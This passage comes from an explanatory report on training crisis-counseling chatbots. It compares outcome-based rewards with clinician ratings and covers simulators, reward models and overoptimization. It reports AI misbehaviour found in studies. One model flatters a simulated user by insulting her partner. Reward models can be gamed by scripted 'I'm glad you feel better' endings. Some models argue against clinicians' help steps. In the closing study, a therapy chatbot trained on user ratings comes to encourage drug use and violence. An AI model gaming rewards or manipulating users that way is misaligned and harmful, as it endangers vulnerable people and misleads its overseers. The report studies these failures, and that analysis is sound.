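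Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, came closer to crisis counseling. They used 1,053 emotional support conversations in which the person seeking support had rated their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after. A conversation this small a collection doesn't contain may still be the best one, so the researchers created more examples in three steps:

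1. A language model read each finished conversation and suggested what the supporter should have said at some point.
2. A second model, trained on the real conversations, continued from the improved reply to the end.
3. A language model estimated how much the person's distress would have fallen, using real conversations and their scores as examples.

This made the dataset five times as large. The researchers trained the model in the second step because untrained models played people who were too agreeable. They also trained a harder version on the quarter of conversations with the worst outcomes.

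Fifteen users then talked to each of five chatbots three times and rated their distress before and after.

| How the chatbot learned | Average fall in distress | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to GPT-3.5, with no further training | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Imitating the best quarter of the real conversations | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Offline reinforcement learning on invented conversations | 1.1 | 2.7 |
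| Imitating the best quarter of the enlarged dataset | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Offline reinforcement learning on the enlarged dataset | 1.7 | 4.2 |

This is the most direct evidence that training on outcomes can teach a model to do more than imitate successful conversations, but it is very limited. The users picked a problem from the dataset and talked about it in all 15 conversations, so they may not have been distressed by it. With so few people, the gap between 1.7 and 1.4 could be due to chance. The gains also came only when Hong and colleagues added rewritten conversations, whose outcomes a language model had estimated.

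### Why long conversations defeat importance weighting

Before a new model talks to anyone in crisis, a developer would like to know from the old records how it would do. Importance weighting is the standard way to estimate this. Each recorded conversation counts for more if the new policy would have been likely to produce its replies:

w = product over all counselor replies of [ p_new(reply | history) / p_counselor(reply | history) ]

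estimated success rate = average of w × Y

The outcome label Y is 1 if the conversation ended well and 0 if it didn't. The same weights can also be used in training, which works well for a single reply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the counselor to send that reply, the conversation gets a weight of 2.

The ratios multiply over a whole conversation. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the counselor to give each of 12 recorded replies, the conversation's weight is 1.2¹² ≈ 8.9. If each reply is 1.5 times as likely, the weight is about 130. Other conversations must have weights far below 1, because the policy can't make every reply more likely.

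Suppose each conversation has twelve ratios, each equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5. A conversation with six of each has a weight of 0.18, and about 2% of the conversations carry 39% of the total weight. An archive of 10,000 conversations would then be as informative as about 690 equally weighted ones, or 47 if the conversations were twice as long.

Real language models would do worse than this because each reply is a long series of choices. If a policy were just 1.05 times as likely as the counselor to write each word of a typical 29-word message, the ratio would be 4.1 for the message and about 24 million for the conversation. The developer also has to estimate the counselor's probabilities with another model, and small errors in those estimates multiply in the same way.

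Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but pulls it toward the counselors' own success rate. It is better to estimate something narrower, such as what would happen if the model wrote one reply at a pivotal moment and the counselor wrote the rest. This estimate uses only one ratio, but it provides little evidence about a chatbot that handles the whole conversation alone.

### Simulated people as a source of reward

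Researchers can avoid the limits of recorded replies by letting the model practice on simulated people. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, gave a language model a persona, a situation and a hidden need, and had it play someone seeking support. After each reply from the chatbot, the simulated person updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 and wrote back. The reward was

r = final emotion score / 100

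The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 scenarios of up to ten turns each, on topics such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. The model wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Its score on a benchmark of similar conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, about the same as GPT-4o's at the time, and the share of conversations that ended with very low emotion scores fell from 76% to 9%. The same algorithm reached only 61.7 without the reasoning step, and models trained that way tended to settle into safe, generic reassurance.

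Wang and colleagues call these rewards verifiable because the simulator follows a fixed procedure to produce them. This makes the score reproducible, but not a measurement of anyone's feelings. By default, the same language model played the simulated people in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning which replies that model scores highly. In everyday conversations outside the training scenarios, the score rose much less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

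Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, improved on this by choosing what the model should practice. They varied how readily the simulated person opened up, how strong their emotions were and how much they trusted the chatbot, in 24 combinations. Training then concentrated on the combinations where the model succeeded about half the time, using the score

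B = 1 − 2 × |success rate − 0.5|

A combination scores 1 if the model handles it well half the time and 0.2 if the model handles it well 90% of the time. Rarely tried combinations get a bonus. A crisis service could never arrange practice like this with real texters.

| Model | Simulated emotion score (0–100) | Human rating (0–4) | Match with human supporters' strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.9 | 2.3 | 17.6% |
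| Trained with the *RLVER* method | 72.0 | 3.0 | 16.7% |
| Trained on selected combinations | 79.2 | 3.5 | 18.1% |

The human ratings make it less likely that the model learned responses that work only on the simulator. The raters did not know which model wrote each conversation, but they only read the conversations, and the chatbots' partners were still simulated. The last column shows that the models' choice of strategy barely moved closer to that of human supporters, even though the emotion score rose by 25 points.

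Training a model on an emotion reward can leave bad habits such as flattery in place. In one example, a simulated illustrator complained that her partner belittled her art. The model trained with the *RLVER* method joined in insulting him, and her emotion score fell from 40 to 10. Wei and colleagues' model acknowledged that she wanted her work taken seriously, and the score rose to 98. The simulator penalized the flattery here, but one that scored agreement highly would have rewarded it.

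Reinforcement learning doesn't always add much to imitation. In *ESCRAG-R1* (2026), a small emotional support model's average score rose from 7.12 to 8.14 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 8.35 after reinforcement learning. Retrieving similar conversations for the model to use brought the score to 8.50.

None of these simulators learned from crisis outcomes, and their scenarios mostly involve everyday troubles. When Gong and colleagues had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generate crisis conversations, distress changed differently than in real ones. A developer could instead train the simulated texter on real transcripts and score each finished conversation with a reward model trained on real outcomes. The simulator would then supply only the texter's messages, and the judgment of what counts as success would come from real people.

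### Systems trained on therapy records

The best-documented commercial system is Ash, a wellbeing app from the company Slingshot AI. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ash's underlying model was trained on more than 100,000 hours of anonymized transcripts related to mental health, and that clinicians' annotations guided the next stage of training. Slingshot AI's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025) adds that a final stage uses reinforcement learning on "immediate and longer-term signals".

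Nebius, which supplied the computers, gives the fullest account of those signals in *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*. It describes a reward with three parts. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts has the most weight. The other two parts are a model of user signals, such as ratings and returning to the app, and scores from a general-purpose language model. So Ash learns partly from what users do after a reply, as a supplement to expert preferences.

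Returning to the app is a poor outcome label, because people may come back either because it helped or because they still feel bad. In slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, Slingshot AI's design principles include features to discourage extensive use. Rewarding the model when users return could work against those features, unless the developers correct for it.

The company also has a much better label, which is users' scores for depression and anxiety symptoms. Hull and colleagues tracked these scores in 305 users for ten weeks, and both fell by about 0.8 standard deviations. There was no comparison group, and users had to have at least moderate symptoms to take part, so some of the fall is probably natural recovery. The study used the scores to evaluate Ash and doesn't describe using them as a training reward. They would be hard to use that way, because the average user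 spent nine hours with the app, and a score taken every two weeks doesn't show which replies helped.

Ash is also not a crisis service. The study excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, and Slingshot AI tells users to contact the 988 lifeline or a local service in an emergency. Stanford researchers used a framework called TherapyGym to train another therapy chatbot by reinforcement learning, but they rewarded clinical skill and safety in its replies rather than any change in the user.

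### Whether there are enough labeled conversations

At the response rate that Zhang and colleagues report, about 435,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in Crisis Text Line's archive would have a survey rating, and 57,000 of those ratings would be negative. All 1.5 million can be labeled by whether they ended in closure or disengagement, with about 420,000 labeled as disengagements. Most services have far less data. The Dutch service's before-and-after scores cover 6,903 texters, and Sahar's collection contains 32,608 chats.

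| Method | Labeled conversations needed | Is a large archive enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating good conversations | 800 per language in Astrin and colleagues | Yes |
| Conditioning on the outcome | Probably thousands, with enough bad endings | Yes |
| Reward model or forecaster | 5,000 for 73% accuracy in Nguyen and colleagues | Yes |
| Pairs from matched moments | About 800 pairs to tell apart two replies that differ by four points | Only for common situations |
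| Offline reinforcement learning | 1,053 real ones, plus generated ones, in Hong and colleagues | Only for replies that counselors already send |
| Importance weighting of whole conversations | Grows exponentially with the number of replies | No |

The numbers in the middle column are enough to run each method, but not to show that it helps people. Learning which of two replies works better takes much more data. To detect a five-point difference in disengagement, a developer needs about 1,200 conversations with each reply, even if counselors had chosen between them at random. Each reply would have to appear in at least one in 1,250 conversations in an archive of 1.5 million, or about one in six in a collection of 7,000.

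Counselors who all follow one method send a narrow range of replies, so collecting more of their conversations wouldn't remove the limit on offline reinforcement learning. Jaques and colleagues' 40 chatbots provided a much wider range. An experiment that randomly shows counselors different approved replies would add variety as well as test the forecaster. A model could learn more about those replies from a few thousand such conversations than from a much larger archive in which counselors nearly always made the same choice.

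## Whether outcome labels can replace human preference ratings

Developers already get reasonably good results by asking clinicians what a good reply looks like and training a model to write such replies. Outcome labels could replace these judgments only if they did everything the judgments do now, including ruling out replies that no counselor has ever sent.

### How developers use clinicians' judgments

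OpenAI has a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them contributed to its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, for example by writing ideal replies to difficult messages or rating the safety of replies from different models. The company also writes detailed guides to ideal and undesired behavior in each kind of sensitive conversation, which it uses to teach the model and to grade it automatically.

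Clinicians who judged 630 replies to difficult messages about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. On more than 1,000 hard test conversations, an automatic grader scored the new model as compliant 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. In 2026, OpenAI added short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to the next. Safe responses improved by 39% in OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm across several conversations.

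Anthropic described a similar approach in December 2025. During reinforcement learning, it rewards its Claude models for appropriate answers. It decides what is appropriate using human preference data and data based on its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn tests about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. In a harder test, the models continued real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

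Neither company reports using crisis outcomes to achieve or measure these large gains. In a 2026 call for independent research on users' wellbeing, Anthropic notes that a single answer often isn't enough to judge by, because someone in distress may not mention self-harm until much later.

### Recognizing a crisis without responding fully

In October 2026, TIME reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help (Nix, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, 2026). The study it describes, Scale AI's *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), gives a less alarming picture.

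Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician revised a model's draft into a list of 6 to 20 things a good reply should do and weighted them by importance. Three language models then decided by majority vote whether a reply met each criterion. The score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

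The median of 25 models scored 71.4% and the best scored 88.4%. The median model met 98.2% of the weighted criteria on not moralizing and 94.5% on avoiding harm, but only 46.0% on calming the person down.

The model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis in 36,337 conversations. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), it missed at least one step toward help that the clinician had asked for. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete cases. The model still offered some route to human help during the conversation in 94.5% of them, and it named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. So only about 2% of recognized crises (5.5% of 35.3%) ended with no route to help. The usual failure was incomplete or generic guidance.

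Reply length makes the scores harder to interpret. The top-scoring model's replies had a median length of 747 words, more than the texter and counselor combined write in an average Crisis Text Line conversation. Adjusting for length moved the model from first place to seventh. A checklist favors replies that cover everything at once, but someone in a crisis may not read to the end. Rein and colleagues don't claim that their scores predict real outcomes.

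When models were shown a reply that met a criterion their own reply had missed, they usually still preferred their own. In 39% of cases involving steps toward help, they explicitly argued that leaving the step out was right. Outcome data could help determine whether the clinician's standard or the model's is better.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes another weakness. In 300 role plays about suicide that 50 licensed clinicians designed for the company Mpathic, leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or developed over a long conversation.

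### Preference learning for counseling

Developers can also train on expert principles without asking experts to rate every reply. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, collected 26,483 messages from people seeking counseling, of which only 529 were about crisis and safety. Four language models from a pool of 20 replied to each message, and GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles:

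- empathy
- relevance to the person's situation
- clarity
- avoiding harm
- encouraging self-exploration
- supporting autonomy
- sensitivity to how ready the person is to change

The researchers, who included experts in social work and psychiatry, averaged the seven scores and kept pairs of replies whose averages differed by at least one point. Two psychotherapists then checked 200 pairs. They agreed with each other on 87% of the pairs and with GPT-4o's choice on an average of 88.5%.

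The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs. They then had a small Llama model write eight new replies to each message, used the reward model to rank them, trained the Llama model to prefer the highest-ranked reply to the lowest, and repeated the process. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the final model's replies to its own 87% of the time, or 77% when the replies were of similar length. A simpler version, trained only on the original pairs, won 73% of comparisons but lost its advantage when the replies were of similar length, winning 49%.

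Psychotherapists also preferred the final model overall. But all the evaluators judged single replies, and the results include no client reports of feeling better. Zhang, Eack and Chen recommend that therapists review the model's replies before clients see them.

Later work shows that training against one mistake can produce another. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) used motivational interviewing, in which a counselor should neither drop the subject nor push too hard when a client argues against changing. They trained three models on pairs in which the rejected reply was too confrontational. All three became worse at keeping the conversation on the client's goal, and only two became better at respecting the client's autonomy. Changing the models' instructions instead of training them improved respect for autonomy without weakening their focus on the goal. A crisis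 chatbot trained in the same one-sided way might stop pressuring people but also stop asking them about suicide.

In *PSY-STEP* (2026), a counseling model with preference training received the lowest scores for hindering clients, but the clients were simulated.

### How much clinicians agree

Training on ratings assumes that clinicians broadly agree on what a good reply is. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Some of that agreement is luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa removes:

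κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two clinicians each find half the replies desirable, they will agree on 50% by chance, and 74% agreement gives a κ of 0.48. If they each find 80% desirable, chance agreement is 68% and κ is only 0.19. OpenAI doesn't report what proportion of replies its clinicians found desirable, so its agreement figure could mean moderate agreement beyond chance or very little.

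In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies. The ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies involving hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about those involving ADHD.

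The interviews suggest that much of this disagreement comes from the psychiatrists' different principles. One first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, and another whether it would keep the person engaged enough to seek help. The third emphasized cultural context and wanted chatbots to state that they were AI and not a professional. Of the 170 replies that the first psychiatrist rated 4 out of 5 for being clear about their limits, the third rated 163 a 2.

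By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of about 11 such psychiatrists would give a reliability of 0.80. Jafari and colleagues object that this average may match no clinician's actual view. It can still be a sensible policy, but it will depend on which clinicians the company hired. The ICCs may also be low partly because the replies were similar in quality, which left raters few real differences to agree on.

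Raters agree more on narrower questions. Three clinicians in Rein and colleagues' study reached a κ of 0.64 on whether replies met particular criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also reports substantial agreement on criteria for replying to people with psychosis, although the raters weren't clinical experts. But raters who agree that a reply names a crisis line may still disagree about whether it should name one.

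| Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clinicians | Whether a reply was desirable | 71–77% |
| Two psychotherapists in Zhang, Eack and Chen | Which of two clearly different replies was better | 87% |
| Three clinicians in Rein and colleagues | Whether a reply met a written criterion | κ = 0.64 |
| Clinicians in Rein and colleagues | The safety of each turn in a conversation | κ of about 0.03 |
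| Three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities on five-point scales | ICC = 0.09–0.30 |

Rein and colleagues abandoned that analysis because agreement on single turns was near zero. Such low agreement suggests that developers may not be able to rely on clinicians to solve the credit assignment problem by marking where a conversation went wrong.

### Whether ratings predict how people feel

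Even if clinicians agreed completely, they could all prefer replies that don't help. No published study appears to have tested directly whether clinicians' choices between replies predict how the client feels afterwards. In *Mind Companion* (2026), experts who didn't know who had written each reply gave GPT-5.2 an average of 5.30 for therapeutic quality and a human therapist 3.52. These averages came from only ten pairs of replies, and nobody measured which replies helped a client more.

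Indirect evidence suggests that trained observers can recognize some of the qualities that matter in crisis calls. Monitors listened to 2,611 calls to 14 helplines and rated the helpers' behavior and the changes in callers. Empathy, respect and collaborative problem solving were associated with better outcomes in crisis calls, but active listening was not. The link may look stronger than it is because the monitors rated both the behavior and the outcomes.

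The opinion of the person being helped is also an imperfect guide. *Beyond Reflection* (Inaba, 2026) analyzed 6,589 role-played counseling sessions in Japanese text chat. The people playing clients scored each session out of 100, and a language model rated the distress in their messages from 0 to 3. The scores correlated with the fall in distress at only 0.27, so one explains about 7% of the variation in the other. Real callers' opinions do carry some information about their state. For *Predictors of caller feedback evaluations following crisis and suicide hotline calls*, Millstein interviewed 710 crisis callers and 349 suicidal callers. Their evaluations two weeks later were significantly related to standardized measures of how they had felt during and after the call.

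### The arguments for and against replacement

The best argument for replacing ratings is that outcome labels can come from texters themselves and cover the whole conversation. A rater who prefers the gentler of two replies can't see that it led to another half hour of going over the same worries.

Outcome labels don't depend on the taste of the psychiatrists a company hires as raters, but someone still has to choose the label. A developer who rewards "helpful" answers instead of a fall in suicidal feeling has made a judgment about what counseling is for, and that judgment will affect every reply the model learns to write.

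The main practical argument against replacing preference ratings is that outcome labels are scarce and slow to collect. If a company discovers that its chatbot mishandles a certain kind of message, clinicians can compare alternative replies within days. Comparing the replies by outcome could take over a thousand conversations with each, and some people would get the worse reply.

Outcome data also provides little information about replies that counselors never send. A trained volunteer wouldn't describe a lethal method to a suicidal texter, so the archive has no examples of how such conversations end. A reward model trained on that archive can't reliably score such a reply, but a clinician can reject it immediately.

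Rare disasters are harder still. If a certain kind of reply causes no deaths in n conversations, the true death rate could still plausibly be as high as

3 / n

To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a service would need to follow up about 300,000 conversations and find no deaths. If a risk of one in 100,000 applied to each of the 1.35 million people a week in NPR's estimate for ChatGPT, it would mean about 13 deaths a week.

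### When calling for help lowers the rating

Suppose a texter has pills within reach and refuses to move them. The counselor can call emergency services, which will probably upset the texter, or keep talking.

| Counselor's choice | Texters who would call the conversation helpful | Texters who would die that night |
|---|---|---|
| Call emergency services | 30% | 0.1% |
| Keep talking | 60% | 2% |

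A model that learned only from the "helpful" answers would keep talking. If the developer subtracted K points for each death, calling for help would be the better choice whenever

K × (0.020 − 0.001) > 0.60 − 0.30

which means whenever K is above about 16. Nearly everyone would consider a death far worse than 16 unhelpful conversations. But the usual labels don't record deaths, so in practice K is zero.

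Real data could be even more misleading. Crisis Text Line doesn't send its survey after an active rescue, so its archive has no ratings from the people best placed to judge the rescue. If the developer used disengagement as the label instead, a conversation would count as a failure if the texter stopped replying on hearing that help was coming. A model trained on scores from the Dutch service 113 could likewise treat chats that counselors ended for safety reasons as mistakes. A record of who survived would be a better label, but anonymous services usually can't obtain one.

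Clinicians would probably do better here, since most would approve of calling for help when someone has the means of suicide at hand and won't move away from them. Their ratings are less reliable in ambiguous cases, as Jafari and colleagues' results on suicidal thoughts suggest. Raters also can't see the effects of an unnecessary intervention. A texter who gets a needless police visit may never contact the service again.

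The decision to intervene should rest on expert judgment, but outcome data could improve how counselors carry it out. For example, it could show whether texters are more likely to accept help or text again later if the counselor explains the decision first. Outcome labels are most useful for choices like this, where several replies are acceptable and counselors already send different ones. They can't replace ratings for decisions meant mainly to prevent something rare and irreversible.

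### Rewarding outcomes within limits set by experts

One way to combine the two is to let outcomes determine the reward and experts determine what the model may not do. The model then maximizes

average outcome, provided that the rate of rule violations ≤ d

where d is the highest rate the experts will accept. In training, the developer can reward each conversation with

outcome − λ × violation

and raise λ (lambda) whenever the model breaks the rules more often than d allows. Chen and colleagues mention an established version of this method, which trains separate models for reward and cost to balance helpfulness against harm. Nobody appears to have published a test of it with crisis outcomes.

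The nearest commercial example is Ash, whose reward combines expert preferences with signals from users. But in a simple weighted sum, a good enough user signal can make up for a poor expert score. A limit on rule violations is meant to prevent that, but a limit d on the average rate still allows some. If d is 0.1%, one conversation in 1,000 can break the rule.

The few things that must never go wrong, such as showing people where to find help, are safer left to a procedure that doesn't depend on what the chat model has learned. On Anthropic's website, a separate small model already scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with helplines when it finds them. This small model can miss someone, but training the chat model for better outcomes wouldn't weaken it.

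Experts also need to set limits on calling for help both too rarely and too often. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a model penalized only for failing to call for help might learn to call for it far too often.

### Using outcomes to choose raters

A developer could also use outcomes to find out which clinicians' judgment to trust. Clinicians would read pairs of recorded conversations without seeing the outcome labels and pick the one they thought ended better for the texter. Those who were right more often would have more influence on the model's training.

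I found no study that has tried this for crisis counseling, and it would be expensive. To distinguish a rater who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 55% of the time, each might have to judge about 1,500 pairs. If the conversations were of average length for Crisis Text Line, each rater would need roughly 140 hours to read them, which would cost $8,400 at the $60 an hour that Zhang, Eack and Chen paid their experts. Comparing groups of raters, such as crisis counselors and psychiatrists, would require less reading from each person.

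The method could also favor the wrong raters. If the label is whether texters found the conversation helpful, a clinician who rightly supports emergency interventions that texters dislike will score badly. The developer should leave such cases out of the scoring and continue to choose raters for those cases by expertise.

### Testing a rating rubric against outcomes

Using outcome labels to check a rubric is easier than using them to check raters, and it has the most evidence behind it. Reflection (putting the client's feelings into words) is considered the core skill in motivational interviewing, so a rubric based on that method would weight it heavily. But Inaba found that affirmation, or praise, was more closely linked to good sessions. Affirmation made up 9.9% of counselors' messages in the third of sessions that clients scored highest and 6.5% in the third they scored lowest. Distress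 also fell more in sessions with more affirmation (a correlation of 0.20), but not in sessions with more reflection.

This fits the earlier evidence on praise, but it doesn't justify dropping reflection from a rubric, because the clients were role-playing and here too praise may have followed improvement. Inaba also trained a model on these sessions to recognize good counseling from five types of behavior. When he applied the model to English conversations with untrained supporters, its predictions correlated at only 0.07 with how much people's emotions improved.

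A developer could use the same approach to set the weights in a rubric. Zhang, Eack and Chen gave their seven principles equal weight, although they acknowledge that the right weights depend on the case. If clinicians scored recorded conversations on each principle, the developer could fit

P(good ending) = sigmoid(b₀ + b₁ × empathy + b₂ × clarity + ...)

and give more weight to principles with larger coefficients. With 500 good endings and 500 bad ones, the developer could estimate how often the rubric ranks a good conversation above a bad one to within about four percentage points. The coefficients could still be confounded. Avoiding harm should also keep a high weight whatever its coefficient, since trained counselors rarely write anything harmful enough for its effect to show.

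### Using ratings where outcomes are missing

Most texters leave no survey answer, and ratings can help fill the gap. A developer could train an automatic grader on clinicians' ratings, have it predict the outcome of every conversation, and correct the predictions with the outcomes that are known:

estimated success rate = average prediction for all conversations + average of (actual − predicted) where the outcome is known

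Suppose the grader predicts that 80% of all conversations ended well. Among those with a known outcome, it predicts 82%, but only 75% did. The grader's estimate is 7 points too high there, so the corrected estimate for all conversations is 80 − 7 = 73%. This correction works if the known outcomes come from a random sample, such as one whose texters the service followed up persistently. It doesn't work with ordinary survey answers, because the grader's error may be different for people who don't respond.

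The closest training evidence is a small experiment by Hong and colleagues that used estimated outcomes for rewritten conversations, but those estimates didn't draw on expert ratings.

A developer could take the same approach one reply at a time, relying on outcomes for replies that counselors often send and on ratings for the rest. The developer would first have to put outcomes and ratings on a common scale, and could do so using replies that have both. A reply that no counselor has ever sent has no outcome to check its ratings against, so the developer has to rely on the experts' judgment until someone tests the reply safely.

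## How a model trained on outcomes can go wrong and how to test it

A model can raise its training score without helping anyone more, so a developer needs other tests to check whether it helps more. Some of these tests need only old transcripts, while others involve people.

### Reading the ending

The easiest way to predict how a conversation ended is to read its last few lines. The predictor that Althoff and colleagues built became noticeably more accurate when its input included lines like "I'm glad you feel better". Relying on such lines becomes a problem if a developer uses the predictor as a reward model, because the chatbot can then raise its score by writing them, whether or not the texter feels better.

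A developer can check whether a reward model relies on goodbyes by scoring the same conversations several times, removing more of the ending each time. If accuracy falls to chance once the goodbyes are gone, the model has learned nothing useful about counseling. Althoff and colleagues' predictor could still distinguish good conversations from bad ones using only the first 20% of the messages, so it wasn't relying on goodbyes alone. A more direct test is to take transcripts in which the texter still wants to die, add "I'm glad you feel better" at the end and score them again. If the scores go up, the reward model isn't ready to be used for training.

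It helps to remove the end of each transcript before training. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil removed the last three messages, but some goodbyes are longer, so cutting where the counselor starts to wrap up would be safer. During training, the developer should also count how often the chatbot tells texters that they feel better when they haven't said so.

### Recognizing the counselor, the year or the service

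Overfitting means learning details of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. If one very good counselor ends every message with the same emoji, a reward model may learn to score messages with that emoji higher.

The usual way to test a predictor can miss this. Althoff and colleagues used 10-fold cross-validation, which divides the conversations into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. They don't mention keeping each counselor's conversations in the same part. Their 7,238 conversations came from at most 408 counselors, an average of at least 17.7 each, so the model was probably trained on other conversations by most of the counselors it was tested on.

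Recognizing the counselor can be worth a lot. If half of all conversations end well, a model that knows only each counselor's true success rate has

AUC = 0.5 + average gap between two counselors' success rates

Nguyen and colleagues' scores suggested that about 3% of the variation in single outcomes is associated with who the counselor was. At that level, two randomly chosen counselors would differ by about 10 percentage points on average in their rate of good outcomes, and predicting outcomes from the counselor's identity alone would give an AUC of about 0.60. All of Althoff and colleagues' measures of counselor behavior together reached 0.606. The comparison is rough because the 3% comes from a different label and a later period, and a model that recognizes good counselors may well pick up habits worth learning. Still, a model could reach a respectable AUC without learning which behaviors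 help.

The remedy is to keep all the conversations of some counselors out of training and test the model on those conversations. If accuracy is much lower than on a random sample, the model was recognizing individual counselors. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 study tested its predictions on unseen counselors, which makes its modest result of 56.6% more believable than a higher figure from a random split.

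A model should also be trained only on earlier years and tested on the most recent one, which gives some idea of how quickly it goes out of date. Althoff and colleagues' data ends in November 2014, when hardly anyone would have wondered whether a crisis counselor was a chatbot. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied 75,777 conversations on a WhatsApp helpline in India, all with human counselors. The share in which the texter suspected AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. A model trained on old transcripts has no good examples of how to respond to that suspicion.

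A model may also fail at a service it wasn't trained on. Inaba's model of good counseling was trained on role-played sessions in Japanese, and its scores were almost unrelated to emotional improvement in English conversations. The language, the helpers and the label all differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. A developer who wants to use a model at a second service should collect some labeled conversations there before trusting its scores.

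### Training too hard on an imperfect score

Even a reward model that passes these tests will make errors, and, as in offline reinforcement learning, picking the highest score favors replies that it overrates. If a chatbot's drafts are all equally good and the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of ten drafts will look about 0.15 better than average and the best of 100 about 0.25 better. In general,

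apparent gain = size of the error × expected maximum of n random draws

where the draws come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The expected maximum is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100.

Real drafts differ in quality. In the table, their true chances of a good ending have a standard deviation of three percentage points, and the reward model's errors still have a standard deviation of ten points.

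| Drafts to choose from | How much better the top-scoring draft looks | How much better it really is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 26 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 34 points | 2.8 points |

More than 90% of the apparent gain isn't real, but the choice still helps a little. Random error therefore wastes effort but doesn't make the chatbot worse.

Harm comes from errors that consistently favor one kind of reply. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a score that is too high by the same amount for every reply. It still ranks the replies correctly, so choosing the top one does no harm. But if the score is five points too high only for replies that avoid the subject of suicide, a chatbot trained on it will learn to avoid the subject.

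With errors of this kind, quality often rises and then falls. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarizes the pattern that Gao and colleagues measured when a reward model picks the best of n drafts. It has roughly this form:

real gain = a × √K − b × K, where K = log n − (n − 1)/n

K measures how far choosing among drafts moves the chatbot from what it would normally write. The first term is the gain from what the reward model gets right, and the second is the loss from its errors. If a is 0.06 and b is 0.02 (made-up values), the real gain peaks at 4.5 percentage points when the chatbot picks from about 25 drafts. It drops to 2.8 points with 1,000 drafts and disappears at about 22,000. Generating 22,000 drafts is impractical, but reinforcement learning can move a model at least as far. Direct preference optimization has the same problem, and quality can start to fall before the first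 pass through the training data is complete.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also describes cases where quality improves steadily, declines immediately, or declines and then improves. So a developer can't work out in advance when to stop and has to measure quality.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show how to do that in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using a cheap language model to score the answers against written criteria. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model from another company score answers to a separate set of questions. The score from the stronger model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the cheap model on the same answers kept climbing, to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger model fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers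 became more uniform and template-like. This would be particularly bad in crisis counseling, where canned replies are associated with worse outcomes.

To counter this, the researchers left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick worked every time. This reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. With half the criteria left out, performance on science questions still fell by 16 points.

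Yang and colleagues' method carries over to crisis outcomes, but their numbers don't, because their reward came from written criteria and their stronger judge was another language model. A developer could train a second reward model on different texters and a different label, such as suicidal feeling instead of helpfulness, and never use it to train the chatbot. If the two reward models' scores start to diverge, the developer should stop training and have clinicians read a sample of conversations from before and after that point. Collecting new outcomes and retraining the reward model also helps, but less each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). At a crisis service, each round would also expose more texters to a model with known faults.

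### Pleasing texters or holding on to them

Another weakness of labels from texters is that a chatbot can influence the person giving them. The best-known demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it a good rating if it supported them. The chatbot gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

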